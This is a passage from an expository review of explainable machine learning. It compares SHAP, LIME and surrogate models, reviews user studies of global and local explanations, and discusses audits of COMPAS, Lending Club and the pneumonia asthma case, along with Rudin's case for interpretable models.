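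Chang and colleagues trained their GAMs to predict outcomes, not to imitate a black box. Distillation avoids some of the ambiguity, because the student learns from the black box's outputs instead of noisy outcomes. But if two features are almost identical, a student can assign an effect to either one with nearly the same fidelity. Training both a tree student and a spline student, as Tan and colleagues did, can show whether a pattern in the curves depends on the algorithm.

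### Disagreement between SHAP and LIME

Kim measured how closely SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and accumulated local effects (ALE) agree when they explain the same model. The tests used logistic regression and three kinds of tree ensemble on 1,000 German credit records, 270 heart disease records and 48,842 American census records. The rank correlation between SHAP and LIME, which is 1 for identical orders of features and −1 for opposite ones, ranged from 0.92 on the heart data to −0.47 on the census data. On the census data, features that ranked high under one method tended to rank low under the other.

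The methods can disagree in this way without any error, because they measure different things. In an additive model, for example, a rare condition might add 20 points for one person in a hundred, while a common one adds 2 points for half the population. LIME estimates the effect of a change in a feature, so it can rank the rare condition first for everyone. The mean absolute SHAP value also depends on how often the feature departs from its average. It is 0.4 for the rare condition and 1 for the common one, so the common condition ranks first.

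SHAP and partial dependence agreed better, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.90, and Kim recommends them as a reliable pair for checking each other. But the two methods aren't very independent. An interventional SHAP value is the height of the centred partial dependence curve plus a share of the interactions. Both methods also query the black box on unrealistic rows, so strange outputs there could distort both in the same way. ALE mostly avoids such rows, so it is a better check when features are correlated.

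### Changing the inputs slightly

A person whose income differs from Ana's by a few pounds would usually expect the same explanation. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested whether LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation give similar explanations for similar inputs, using 32 data sets. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in the output. The black-box models were logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees.

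From each data set, they took up to five cases per class that all three models classified correctly, and up to five that all three got wrong. They then made 20 slightly altered copies of each case and compared the explanations. They also measured faithfulness, which compares the attributions with the changes in output that result from altering the features, and complexity, which is higher when an explanation spreads importance over more features. The table gives the range of average scores across groups of models that differ in accuracy.

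| | Faithfulness (1 is best) | Change in explanation (0 is best) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.12 to 0.45 | 2.4 to 5.0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.89 to 1.46 | 2.6 to 5.2 |
| Feature ablation | 0.79 to 0.99 | 0.02 to 0.64 | 1.5 to 3.2 |

Feature ablation looks the most faithful by a wide margin. Pereira and colleagues suspect this is because the faithfulness score relies on nearly the same operation as the method, so both can miss the same effects. Suppose a model returns the larger of two features, both features are 1 for some case, and their averages are 0. Replacing either feature with its average leaves the output at 1, so feature ablation gives both features zero credit. A faithfulness score that also replaces one feature at a time can't detect this error. The Shapley rule would divide the credit equally between the two features.

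A second measure of faithfulness, which removes features in order of importance and tracks the output, hardly separated the three methods. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, also from 2026, found a similar lack of contrast. For a boosted tree model, it reports a fidelity score of about 0.62 for both SHAP and LIME, whether the program removed the top 3 features or the top 82. The score alone can't show whether the top three features determine nearly the whole prediction or whether removing them produces an input so unusual that further changes make no difference.

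LIME was generally the most stable method in the tests by Pereira and colleagues, but stability is of little use without faithfulness, since a program that returned the same numbers for every case would be perfectly stable. Their settings may have moved LIME closer to giving the same numbers for every case. They weighted the perturbed copies with a kernel width of 0.1, and with many features even small changes add up to a distance much larger than that. Most copies would then have almost no weight, and the penalty in the regression would pull the coefficients towards zero whatever the black box did. Pereira and colleagues think LIME's erratic faithfulness probably comes from the neighbourhood width.

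Kernel SHAP's instability may also be partly due to its settings. It used 200 samples per explanation, while the data sets had 93 features on average and one had 1,776. A regression with 1,776 unknown coefficients and 200 data points has no unique solution without extra constraints. More samples would probably have made the values more stable but required more computation.

Typical scores can hide rare failures. Feature ablation usually changed little, but its largest recorded change in one group of models was 72.6. Explanations were no more reliable for more accurate black boxes, and their reliability differed little between correctly and incorrectly classified cases. Complexity rose with the number of features (correlation 0.71), partly because the measure's maximum is the natural logarithm of that number, which is 2.3 for 10 features and 4.6 for 100.

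### Noise in local and global rankings

Kim found the opposite for stability, with SHAP steadier than LIME. The variation in SHAP's feature ranks stayed below 14% of their average in every condition, while LIME's reached 40% when there were many features. LIME's lists of the top three features had an average overlap of 0.52, where 1 means identical lists. Two lists that share two of three features score 0.5, so about one feature in three typically changed.

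The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Kim compared ranks, while Pereira and colleagues compared the attributions themselves. Most of Kim's models were also tree ensembles, which have exact SHAP algorithms that don't use random samples. SHAP may therefore be stable when computed exactly but not when Kernel SHAP estimates it from 200 samples.

*A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (2025) measures global and local stability by altering credit data and comparing the resulting SHAP rankings. It concludes that good predictions alone don't make a credit model reliable. For example, two versions of a scorecard might predict defaults equally well but differ in the main reasons for refusing the same person.

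Averaging over many cases makes a global summary steadier, but it doesn't always remove the noise. Suppose a feature's true SHAP values are all zero, and the program estimates each with a normally distributed random error of standard deviation $s$. As the number of cases grows, positive and negative errors cancel in an averaged curve, but not in a bar chart of mean absolute values, where the bar approaches about $0.8s$. A feature that the black box never uses can then rank above one with a small but real effect. Computing the values twice with different random seeds would reveal this, because the two sets of values for that feature would be unrelated even though its bar had the same height both times.

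## Studies of people using global and local explanations

An explanation can match the black box closely and still be useless to the reader. Researchers test whether people can use explanations by showing the explanations to volunteers and asking them questions. These studies measure four outcomes, which are easy to confuse.

Suppose the bank gives a new loan officer the surrogate "income minus debts". She understands the explanation if she can work out that it gives Ana a score of 35. She can predict the model if she knows that the bank's model gives Ana 15. She has found the model's fault if she notices that the model penalises self-employed people for earning more than 40. She trusts the model if she is willing to use its scores to decide on loans. She would probably understand this surrogate but get Ana's score wrong and miss the fault, and she might trust the model anyway.

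### Understanding the explanation

In the 2017 paper that introduced BETA, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues tested it online with 33 people. Each person saw one of three summaries of the neural network that labels people depressed or healthy, and answered five questions. One question was whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to be labelled healthy and, if not, what else would have to be true of her. Another 11 people answered the same questions using versions of BETA's rules tailored to each question.

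| Explanation | Correct answers | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| BETA | 94.5% | 160 |
| Interpretable decision set | 89.2% | 231 |
| Bayesian decision list | 83.7% | 368 |
| BETA, tailored to the question | 98.3% | 78 |

If the 33 people were split evenly, each format received about 55 answers, and BETA led the decision set by about three correct answers. The differences in time are larger. People using the decision list took more than twice as long as people using BETA's rules, probably because they had to work through the list in order. The paper gives no margins of error for either measure.

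Lakkaraju and colleagues explain in their account of the same study that they judged answers by the logic of the explanation shown. The study therefore tested how well participants read the rules, not what they knew about the network. Participants could have earned a perfect score with a short set of random rules. If the rules shown matched the network's labels for about 85% of the people it classified, as BETA's did in the fidelity tests, a participant who read them perfectly would still get the network's label wrong for about 15%.

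People using the tailored explanations had an advantage that a real user might not have, because the experimenters had picked the features to suit the question. For a question about a smoker who doesn't exercise, people saw rules whose regions were defined by smoking and exercise, so they could go straight to the right region. A doctor would have to know which features to ask for.

Lakkaraju and colleagues wanted to run the same comparison with LIME, but a few trial participants found the questions almost impossible to answer because LIME doesn't show which cases its explanations apply to. The researchers instead showed 12 people both kinds of explanation and asked which they would rather use for such questions. All 12 chose MUSE, the successor to BETA. This comparison measured only preference, not accuracy or speed, and the questions were about groups of patients, which suits a global explanation.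 LIME might have done much better if the question had been why the network labelled one patient depressed.

### Curves, trees and rules

In the revised version of their distillation paper, Tan and colleagues compared additive curves with other global summaries of a network that predicts bicycle rentals. The 50 participants were doctoral students in science and engineering or graduates who had taken a machine learning course. Tan and colleagues call them practitioners in the conclusion, but the participants may not represent people who build models for a living.

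Each participant saw only one explanation. They ranked the features by importance, described how demand depends on the hour, worked out how the prediction changes when the temperature rises from 15 to 20 at 11 o'clock, and looked for an error in the data. The deeper tree had four levels because people could not have read a larger one on a sheet of paper. A tree would have needed six levels and 64 leaves to match the fidelity of the full set of curves.

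| | Curves, 5 features | Tree, 4 levels | Curves, 2 features | Tree, 2 levels | Linear model, 2 features | 5 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked the top two features | 75% | 58% | 100% | 86% | 83% | 0% |
| Ranked all five features | 45% | 0% | – | – | – | 0% |
| Described the daily peaks | 75% | 0% | 57% | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| Worked out the temperature effect | 33% | 25% | 14% | 100% | 83% | 0% |
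| Found the data error | 33% | 8% | – | – | – | 0% |
| Average minutes taken | 11.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 14.9 |

The percentages suggest groups of 12 people in the first two columns, 7 in the next two and 6 in the last two, so only large differences are informative. Nine of the 12 people with five curves noticed that demand peaks in the morning and again in the late afternoon, while none of the 12 with the four-level tree did. A gap that wide would occur by chance about once in 3,000 studies. Most people with the tree thought demand rises to a single peak in the afternoon. The difference in time between these two groups is less certain because individual times varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 15 minutes among people with the tree.

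Curves were worse than the small tree for exact calculations. All seven people with the small tree worked out the temperature effect, compared with one of the seven with two curves. A tree presumably makes this easier because it shows its predictions as numbers, while someone with a curve has to estimate two heights and subtract. The advantage disappeared with the larger tree, where only a quarter of people could do the task.

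The linear model shows most clearly that people can understand an explanation without understanding the black box. Its six readers were the fastest, and five of them calculated the temperature effect exactly as the model gives it. All six also said that demand rises with the hour. That is a correct reading of the linear model, which can only show a steady rise or fall, but it is false of bicycle rentals and of the network, whose predictions peak twice on working days.

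People did badly with rules in this study, although they answered more than 83% of questions correctly with every rule format in the BETA study. One reason is that the five rules overlapped, which BETA's objective penalises. Tan and colleagues used an older algorithm because newer rule lists could not predict a number. Another reason is that this study asked how much each feature matters, which curves show, whereas the BETA study asked about the conditions for a label, which rules state. People could find an answer when a rule stated it directly. For example, one rule was about demand at 5pm on working days, and four of the six people who saw the rules described the rush-hour peaks.

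*Interpreting Predictive Models* instead uses a decision tree to summarise a random forest that predicts diabetes risk, and reports that people reasoned better with the tree than with rule-based alternatives. In each of these three studies, the format the researchers proposed did best overall. The studies don't establish which format is best in general, but they do show that people can read short global explanations accurately.

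### Predicting what the model will do

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) argues that people understand a model only if they can predict its output for new cases. To measure this, it has people predict the model's output whenever they feel confident. The share of those predictions that are right is called human precision.

They developed anchors because LIME can mislead readers on exactly this point. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight. A reader might then expect "not" to count as positive in another sentence, where it doesn't. An anchor is a rule $A$ that fixes the prediction for a case $x$ almost regardless of everything else:

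$$P\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } A\bigr) \ge 0.95$$

Here $f$ is the black box and $z$ is a perturbed copy of $x$. For the film review, the anchor is that the review contains both "not" and "bad". For Ana, one anchor is that the applicant is self-employed, with an income of at least 50 and debts of more than 10. Anyone who meets these conditions is refused. If an applicant doesn't meet them, the reader knows that the rule doesn't apply.

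In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people predicted a model's behaviour on unseen cases more precisely and with less effort when given anchors than when given linear explanations or no explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that global surrogates may make people's predictions less precise, because a simple model can't capture everything a complex one does and readers can't tell where it fails.

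Human precision counts only the cases in which people commit to a prediction. Suppose the loan officer has to predict the bank's decision on 100 applicants, ten of whom are self-employed. With "income minus debts", she would be confident about all 100 and right about at least 90. With Ana's anchor, she might be confident about only four and right about all four, which would give her a precision of 100%, but she would have to guess the other 96 decisions. A fair comparison of global and local explanations therefore has to report how many cases people were willing to predict as well as how often they were right.

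*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a 2022 survey of user studies, lists several other studies of prediction that found no significant benefit from explanations. In one study, anchors, LIME and prototypes (typical examples of a class) made no significant difference for text. In another, none of LIME, Integrated Gradients or a surrogate model significantly improved people's predictions of what a logistic regression or BERT, a language model, would output. The survey also lists a study in which a mix of three techniques made such predictions worse.

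An explanation may help people even if a study finds no significant effect. If two groups each make 100 independent predictions and get about 60% right, the difference between them must be at least about 14 percentage points to be significant by the usual standard. A study of that size could easily miss an improvement of five or ten points.

The evidence that explanations help people predict a black box's output therefore favours a local method, though not consistently. The studies of BETA and of additive curves didn't test prediction directly. Their participants could see the explanation while they answered from it, and the BETA answers were marked against that explanation. A direct test would show people new cases, ask them to predict the black box's output with and without the explanation, and mark their answers against the actual output. A test of a global summary should include cases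 that the summary gets wrong, such as Ana's.

### Finding faults

The last task in the study by Tan and colleagues comes closest to testing whether people can find faults using global explanations. The data contained an error that the network had learned, which made demand look low in spring and high in winter. Four of the 12 people given five curves found the error, compared with one of the 12 given the larger tree and none of the six given rules. The difference between curves and trees is in the expected direction, but chance alone would produce one at least this large in about a third of such studies.

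Unlike an auditor, the participants were also told that there was exactly one error and asked where it might be. Two thirds of those with the curves still didn't find it. Someone reading the same curves without this hint might not have looked for an error at all. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar limit for local explanations, which were ineffective when users didn't already know what to look for.

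Curves were also well suited to showing this error, because it affected one feature and was visible in that feature's plot. In the loan model, even a careful reader of the income curve would miss the model's fault. BETA's rules could reveal it, but the BETA study didn't ask people to look for faults.

The survey lists a study of local explanations in which saliency maps (heatmaps of the parts of an image that influenced a prediction) did not help people predict when an image classifier would fail. Predicting failures is a different task from finding a fault in the whole model. A person might spot one wrong prediction without knowing its cause, or know that a model is biased without knowing which predictions are wrong.

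In practice, an auditor would probably use both kinds of explanation. *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (2020) describes a study in which participants could do this. Each participant audited a random forest's predictions for 12 patients in a questionnaire that took about 45 minutes. For each patient, they saw local explanations, such as Shapley values and plots of how the prediction would change with one feature, and could also consult global importance scores and partial dependence curves. This design is closer to real work than a single question about a single plot, but it tests whether several explanations are useful together, so it can't show how much the global ones contribute.

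### Trust, satisfaction and speed

*Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) tested global and local explanations on the same participants. The black box labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers recruited 42 people online, mostly under 40, and showed them four kinds of explanation. Two were global surrogates: a logistic regression that lists influential words and a decision tree that gives rules. The others were LIME and anchors. Cesarini and colleagues place anchors between global and local, because each anchor rule covers a group of cases.

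Participants rated their satisfaction with each explanation of one review, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). For another review, they chose the explanation they trusted most, and 39 participants gave a valid answer.

| Explanation | Scope | Satisfaction | Chosen as most trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Global | 3.04 | 27 |
| Decision tree | Global | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchors | Group of cases | 2.62 | 1 |
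| LIME | Local | 2.55 | 2 |

Participants strongly preferred global explanations for trust, choosing them in 36 of 39 cases. The preference was weak for satisfaction, where even the best average score was close to the middle of the scale. Cesarini and colleagues suggest that global explanations seem more natural because they use words that people expect to matter in a film review, while local ones often pick out rarer words. In support of this, some participants who chose the tree wrote that its words were related to films or that it sounded like a review.

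These comments suggest that people judged explanations by how plausible they were, since they had no way to check their fidelity. The logistic regression agreed with the black box on about 99% of reviews, so the most trusted explanation was also faithful. But three times as many people chose the tree as chose LIME and anchors combined, even though the tree disagreed with the black box on about a quarter of reviews when it could use the 10,000 most common words.

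Cesarini and colleagues measured usefulness by comparing how quickly people labelled a review with and without an explanation. Anchors were the most useful by this measure. In general, rules helped more than lists of words, and local explanations helped more than global ones. However, participants were judging the reviews, not predicting the black box's output, so a hint such as "not bad" may save someone from reading the rest of a review without teaching them anything about the model. Cesarini and colleagues considered testing how well people understood the model, but left this out because understanding is hard to compare across methods.

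The study tested only one method for each combination of scope and format, so it can't separate the effect of being global from other differences. Logistic regression differs from LIME in more than scope, and decision trees also differ from anchors in length. In the technical tests, the tree's rules averaged about eight conditions when many words were available, while anchors averaged fewer than two. People may have found anchors quicker to use partly because they are shorter.

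People can find explanations helpful even when tests show no benefit. In the user study for *LEAFAGE* (2018), a local method that explains predictions through similar examples and feature importance, participants found having an explanation more helpful for making decisions than having none. But when the researchers tested what participants had learnt, explanations gave no significant advantage, and participants given explanations based on feature importance did worse than those given none. The researchers suspect that their test was too simple to detect a general benefit, but that wouldn't explain why feature importance did worse. They conclude that it may have confused people.

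People with machine learning experience can have the same problem. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, examined how data scientists use interpretability tools. According to *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), it found that practitioners often use these tools without fully understanding them. They could therefore misplace their trust even when an explanation is correct. For example, a data scientist might read Ana's Shapley value of zero for income as proof that her income made no difference to the decision.

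Lakkaraju and Bastani showed in a study of experts in law and criminal justice that a high-fidelity summary can lead people to trust a model that doesn't deserve it. Higher trust is therefore not a benefit in itself. A useful test would check whether an explanation makes people trust a sound model more and a flawed one less.

Researchers can check that participants understand an explanation before measuring how they use it. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* did this in an interview study of ten machine learning practitioners with 1 to 20 years of experience. The practitioners first worked through a tutorial that introduced the tool and tested their understanding of it, so that the researchers could judge whether later answers were based on a sound understanding of the explanations. The sessions took 1.7 hours on average, compared with about 13 minutes for the online survey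 by Cesarini and colleagues. Careful studies of explanations tend to have few participants partly because each session takes so long.

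## Audits and real uses of global explanations

In most user studies, volunteers answered questions that a researcher had set, but someone who checks a model for a hospital or a lender doesn't know whether it has a fault or where to look for one. The best-known case of a readable model exposing a fault comes from medicine, and that model was a GAM trained on real outcomes, not a surrogate of a black box.

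### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who died than for a random patient who survived, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

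The project also tried a rule learner, which was less accurate but easy to read. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* recounts that the researchers took this rule to the doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to decide admissions would send home patients with asthma, whose lower death rate depended on being admitted.

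*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the project then rejected the neural networks and chose logistic regression. The researchers knew several ways to correct what a network had learned about asthma, but they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received intensive treatment, a network might treat pregnancy as a sign of low risk.

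Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA²M (a GAM with some pair terms) on 14,199 patients from the project, 11% of whom had died. The model found the asthma pattern again. It also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but recommend investigating before changing the model. The curve for heart rate also revealed that the dataset recorded normal rates as zero, which left the curve with no data between 40 and 120.

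An expert can repair the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting the asthma column before training would be less safe, because a correlated feature such as wheezing could absorb part of the effect, where it would be harder to notice.

Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. In a talk, Caruana (2022) said the original version was correct for an insurer, who wants to predict deaths under existing care, but not for a doctor choosing a treatment. Accuracy on test data can't reveal the problem, because the test patients received the same care as the training patients.

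The case shows what a GAM can reveal about data, but it is weaker evidence about post-hoc explanation because there was no black box to explain. Caruana and colleagues are certain that the 1990s networks had also learned the asthma pattern. The inference is reasonable, but distilling the networks into a GAM would have tested it.

### A readable model with 4,456 terms

Caruana and colleagues also trained a GA²M to predict which hospital patients would return within 30 days, using 195,901 patients and 3,956 features. Because the model had 4,456 terms, they listed the terms that most raised individual patients' risk rather than trying to read the whole model.

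One patient had a predicted risk of 93%, and the top six terms were all drug doses, several of them for chemotherapy. Together they add 1.54 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds of returning by about 4.7 (the paper gives a tripling) and would raise a typical patient's risk from 9% to about 31%. The rest of the increase comes from terms further down the list. A doctor who reads only the top six terms therefore sees about a third of the explanation, measured in log odds, even though every term can be inspected.

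### Comparing a score with what happened

Outsiders often can't query a commercial model and have only a table of past cases with their scores. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, designed an audit for this situation. It also requires the real outcomes, such as whether each borrower defaulted. The auditor trains two additive models on the same features:

- The mimic model predicts the score, so it is an ordinary surrogate.
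- The outcome model predicts what actually happened.

Tan and colleagues subtract the outcome model's curve for a feature from the mimic model's curve to see where the score assigns more or less risk than the outcomes justify. They retrain both models on many samples of the data and calculate a 95% confidence interval for each difference to distinguish real differences from noise.

The two curves need a common scale, but raw risk scores do not always rise evenly with risk. A score used by the Chicago police, for example, was almost unrelated to the outcome below 350, but above 350 the risk rose steeply. Tan and colleagues therefore convert such scores so that equal steps in the score correspond to equal steps in the log odds of the outcome.

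They tested the mimic model on two scores whose inputs they knew. One estimates whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon, giving 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The mimic model recovered these three numbers and gave every other feature zero. The other was the Chicago score, which predicts involvement in a shooting. The police released 16 features and said that the score used eight of them. The mimic model's curves were flat for the other eight, including race and sex, although the outcome model found some signal in them.

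### What the audit found in COMPAS

COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of several thousand people in one county through a public records request. On these data, COMPAS and the outcomes agreed about the effect of previous offences, and about age between 20 and 70. They disagreed elsewhere:

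- COMPAS gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, while the outcome model put the risk of young people highest.
- It gave African Americans more risk, and white people less, than the outcomes justified.
- It gave women more risk, and men less, than the outcomes justified.

The curves also differed above age 70, but only 0.5% of the sample, about 35 people, was that old. People aged 18 to 20 made up 3%.

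The mimic model reproduced COMPAS scores poorly, with a typical error of 2.0 points on a scale from 1 to 10. If the scores were spread evenly, this error would leave about half of their variance unexplained. A random forest did no better, so the additive form isn't the cause. Adding 3,000 people reduced the error only to 1.98, so a small sample isn't the main cause either.

Tan and colleagues suspect that the data lack features that COMPAS uses, and devised a test for this. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, the mimic model and the outcome model should make errors on the same people. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other scores. The test can't detect a missing feature that affects the score but is unrelated to the outcome, although that would be a serious fault in a risk score.

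Missing features also affect what the audit can show about race. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) criticises ProPublica for fitting a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluding that COMPAS depends on race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a surrogate model can depend on race even when the score it approximates does not.

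The comparison with outcomes partly answers this objection. Suppose COMPAS uses a questionnaire answer that isn't in the data, and African American defendants more often give the answer that raises the score. The mimic model will attribute the effect to race. If the answer also predicts reoffending, the outcome model will do the same. The two race curves then differ only if the answer has a larger effect in the score than in the outcomes. The audit therefore suggests that COMPAS overstates the risk of African American defendants, whichever features it uses, but it doesn't show that COMPAS uses race. Tan and colleagues add that the recorded outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination, in which case the true overstatement could be larger.

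### What it found at Lending Club

Tan and colleagues also audited the risk ratings of Lending Club, an online lender, for loans from 2007 to 2011. The mimic model fitted better here, with an error of 2.5 on a scale from 2 to 36 when it included pair terms. The test showed no sign of missing features.

The interesting difference was in the pair term for loan year and mortgage status. Having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans from 2007 and 2008, around the time of the subprime housing crisis, than for later loans. The ratings showed the same pattern, but much more weakly. Tan and colleagues suggest that the lender updated its model slowly. Hindsight could also explain the gap, because the outcome model was trained on how the loans ended, which Lending Club could not have known when it rated them.

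An auditor who had checked only race and sex would have missed this difference. For Tan and colleagues, the main advantage of comparing whole models is that the auditor needn't know in advance what to look for. The method doesn't show why a difference exists. The low scores for 18-year-olds, for example, could come from sparse data, a deliberately simple formula or a missing feature.

### A credit model that broke a rule

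The distillation paper by Tan and colleagues includes an audit that checks a model against a definite rule. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition for explainable models and encouraged competitors to make 16 features monotonic, so that increasing each one could only raise or only lower the prediction. Tan and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network on the data without this constraint, then examined the curves of additive models trained to imitate it.

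The output moved in the expected direction for 15 of the 16 features. The exception was the number of months since the applicant last opened a credit account. The output should have fallen as this number grew, but it rose. Partial dependence, averaged SHAP values and averaged gradients all showed the same reversal.

Tan and colleagues then queried the network directly. They set the feature to a range of values for each applicant and recorded the outputs, which rose with the feature for 70% of applicants. The curve therefore matched the average and most applicants, but not the other 30%.

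On the 15 features that passed, the network could still break the rule for a minority of applicants, as the loan model does with income. Looking at the individual outputs that are averaged to make each partial dependence curve would show whether it does.

The cause of the reversal is unknown. Someone who opened an account last month has also opened at least one in the past year, and the number of accounts opened in the past year is another feature in the data. The network may have learned too large an effect for one feature and a reversed effect for the other that offsets it.

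### What financial firms use

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Three quarters of them used AI, and 81% of those used some method of explanation. Feature importance, a general ranking of the features, was the most common at 72%, followed by Shapley values at 64%. More than half of the firms used three or more methods.

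An importance ranking wouldn't have revealed the reversed feature in the credit model, because it shows how much each feature matters but not in which direction. Shapley values may be popular partly because programs can compute them exactly and quickly for boosted trees, which were the most common type of model, at 32% of all uses.

Firms could use explanations without feeling that they understood their models. Only 34% said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they partly understood it, largely because other companies had supplied the models. A bank that buys a model is therefore in much the same position as an outside auditor.

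The regulators published their next survey in October 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 86% of the 196 respondents used AI, though the mix of firms and the questions had changed since 2024. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) puts generative AI at 56% of reported systems, whereas foundation models (large general-purpose models) accounted for 17% of uses in 2024. Other companies supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated as most important.

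### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions people should replace black boxes instead of explaining them. If a surrogate matches the black box perfectly, it can make the decisions itself. If it doesn't, some of its explanations are wrong. At 90% agreement, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a user who doesn't know which ones can't trust the explanations or the black box.

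The last step is too strong when the user can see the black box's output. A loan officer who sees that Ana's real score differs from the one given by "income minus debts" knows not to use that surrogate for her. But even where the outputs agree, the surrogate may rely on different features from the black box. Rudin considers this the more important problem, and Lakkaraju and Bastani's example with two identical features shows that it can occur at 100% fidelity.

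Rudin has practical objections too. If a black box is faulty, adding an explanation model gives its owner two models to debug. Judges may also need to add facts that a score ignores. COMPAS doesn't consider the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. COMPAS also requires more than 130 inputs. If people mistype each input 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

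She also rejects the idea that readable models are generally less accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Understanding the results helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions by much more than that. To predict reoffending, she reports, three short rules based on age and past crimes are as accurate as COMPAS.

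The simplest reply to Rudin is that outsiders can't replace a model they don't own. A journalist who studies COMPAS needs to know how it treats people now, whatever the courts ought to use. Rudin accepts that companies profit from secrecy and sees no solution except policy. Her argument is therefore mainly for those who choose or regulate models, and doesn't make an audit like *Distill-and-Compare* pointless.

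Another reply, made in *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, is that readable models can't adequately handle many real problems. The paper cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. The asthma case complicates this argument because the neural networks had the best test scores, but the scores measured how well they predicted deaths under existing care, not what would happen if hospitals acted on their predictions.

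*No silver bullet* points out that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and argues that such models also need explaining. The hospital model with 4,456 terms is a good example. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* takes Rudin's side, arguing that existing investment in black boxes encourages companies to market explanations as a substitute for readable models.

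### What replacement costs in accuracy

Rudin's dilemma concerns fidelity, but whether to replace a model depends on accuracy. A student can disagree with its network and still predict the outcome equally well, if the disagreements are mostly on cases the network got wrong. The distillation paper reports how well both the large networks and their tree students predicted the real outcomes. AUCs are in percent, and higher is better, while lower is better for errors.

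| Data | Measure | Network | Tree student |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit data | AUC | 79.37 | 79.42 |
| Pneumonia | AUC | 82.18 | 82.24 |
| Telescope signals (Magic) | AUC | 94.06 | 90.75 |
| Loan scores | Error | 1.91 | 2.35 |
| Bicycle rentals | Error | 0.38 | 0.98 |

On the credit and pneumonia data, replacing the network with its student would not lower AUC, so Rudin's advice to use an interpretable model instead of a black box holds here. The pneumonia student ranks patients as well as the network does, even though their outputs typically differ by 0.35 in log odds.

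On the telescope data, the network puts 5.9% of pairs in the wrong order and the student 9.3%. On the bicycle rental data, the student's mean squared error is almost seven times the network's. Even with pair terms, the student only matches the small network, which has eight hidden units. On the loan data, however, the large network's student has a lower error (2.35) than the small network (2.71), so a readable model can be less accurate than one black box but more accurate than another.

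The ties may reflect how unpredictable the outcomes are. Whether someone dies or defaults depends on much that isn't in the data, so subtle interactions are hard to learn and a complex model has little advantage. Bicycle demand is easier to predict from the time and date. Five data sets can't confirm this explanation, but other results are consistent with it. For reoffending and loan defaults, the outcome models in *Distill-and-Compare* were about as accurate as random forests. On hospital readmissions, Caruana and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.783 for their GA²M and 0.784 for boosted trees.

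The large gaps are evidence against a model with one curve per feature, but not against all readable models. Someone who noticed that rentals follow a different pattern at weekends could build separate models for weekdays and weekends, the kind of reworking Rudin recommends. A GAM trained directly on the outcomes might also do better than a student.

These networks date from 2018, and additive models now compete with better boosted trees and with tabular foundation models such as TabPFN. In the 2026 benchmark by Dimitriadis and colleagues, a spline-based GA²M beat most but not all of its rivals. In the fuel economy example of Craig and colleagues, TabPFN had a large lead over a lasso, but a lasso fits only straight lines, so the example doesn't show how much of the gap a GAM would close. Jia and colleagues used TabPFN to choose which interactions an EBM should include, which is a way to benefit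 from a black box without deploying it.

### Language models

BETA and GAMs rely on features that mean the same thing in every case. An income of 50 is comparable across applicants, but the seventeenth word may be "income" in one prompt and "the" in another, so a curve for it would be meaningless.

An explanation of a model that only labels texts can use the presence of particular words as features, as in the film review surrogates of Cesarini and colleagues. A chatbot is harder to summarise because it takes almost any text and replies with more text. Someone has to choose which properties of the prompt to record and how to turn each reply into a number or a label.

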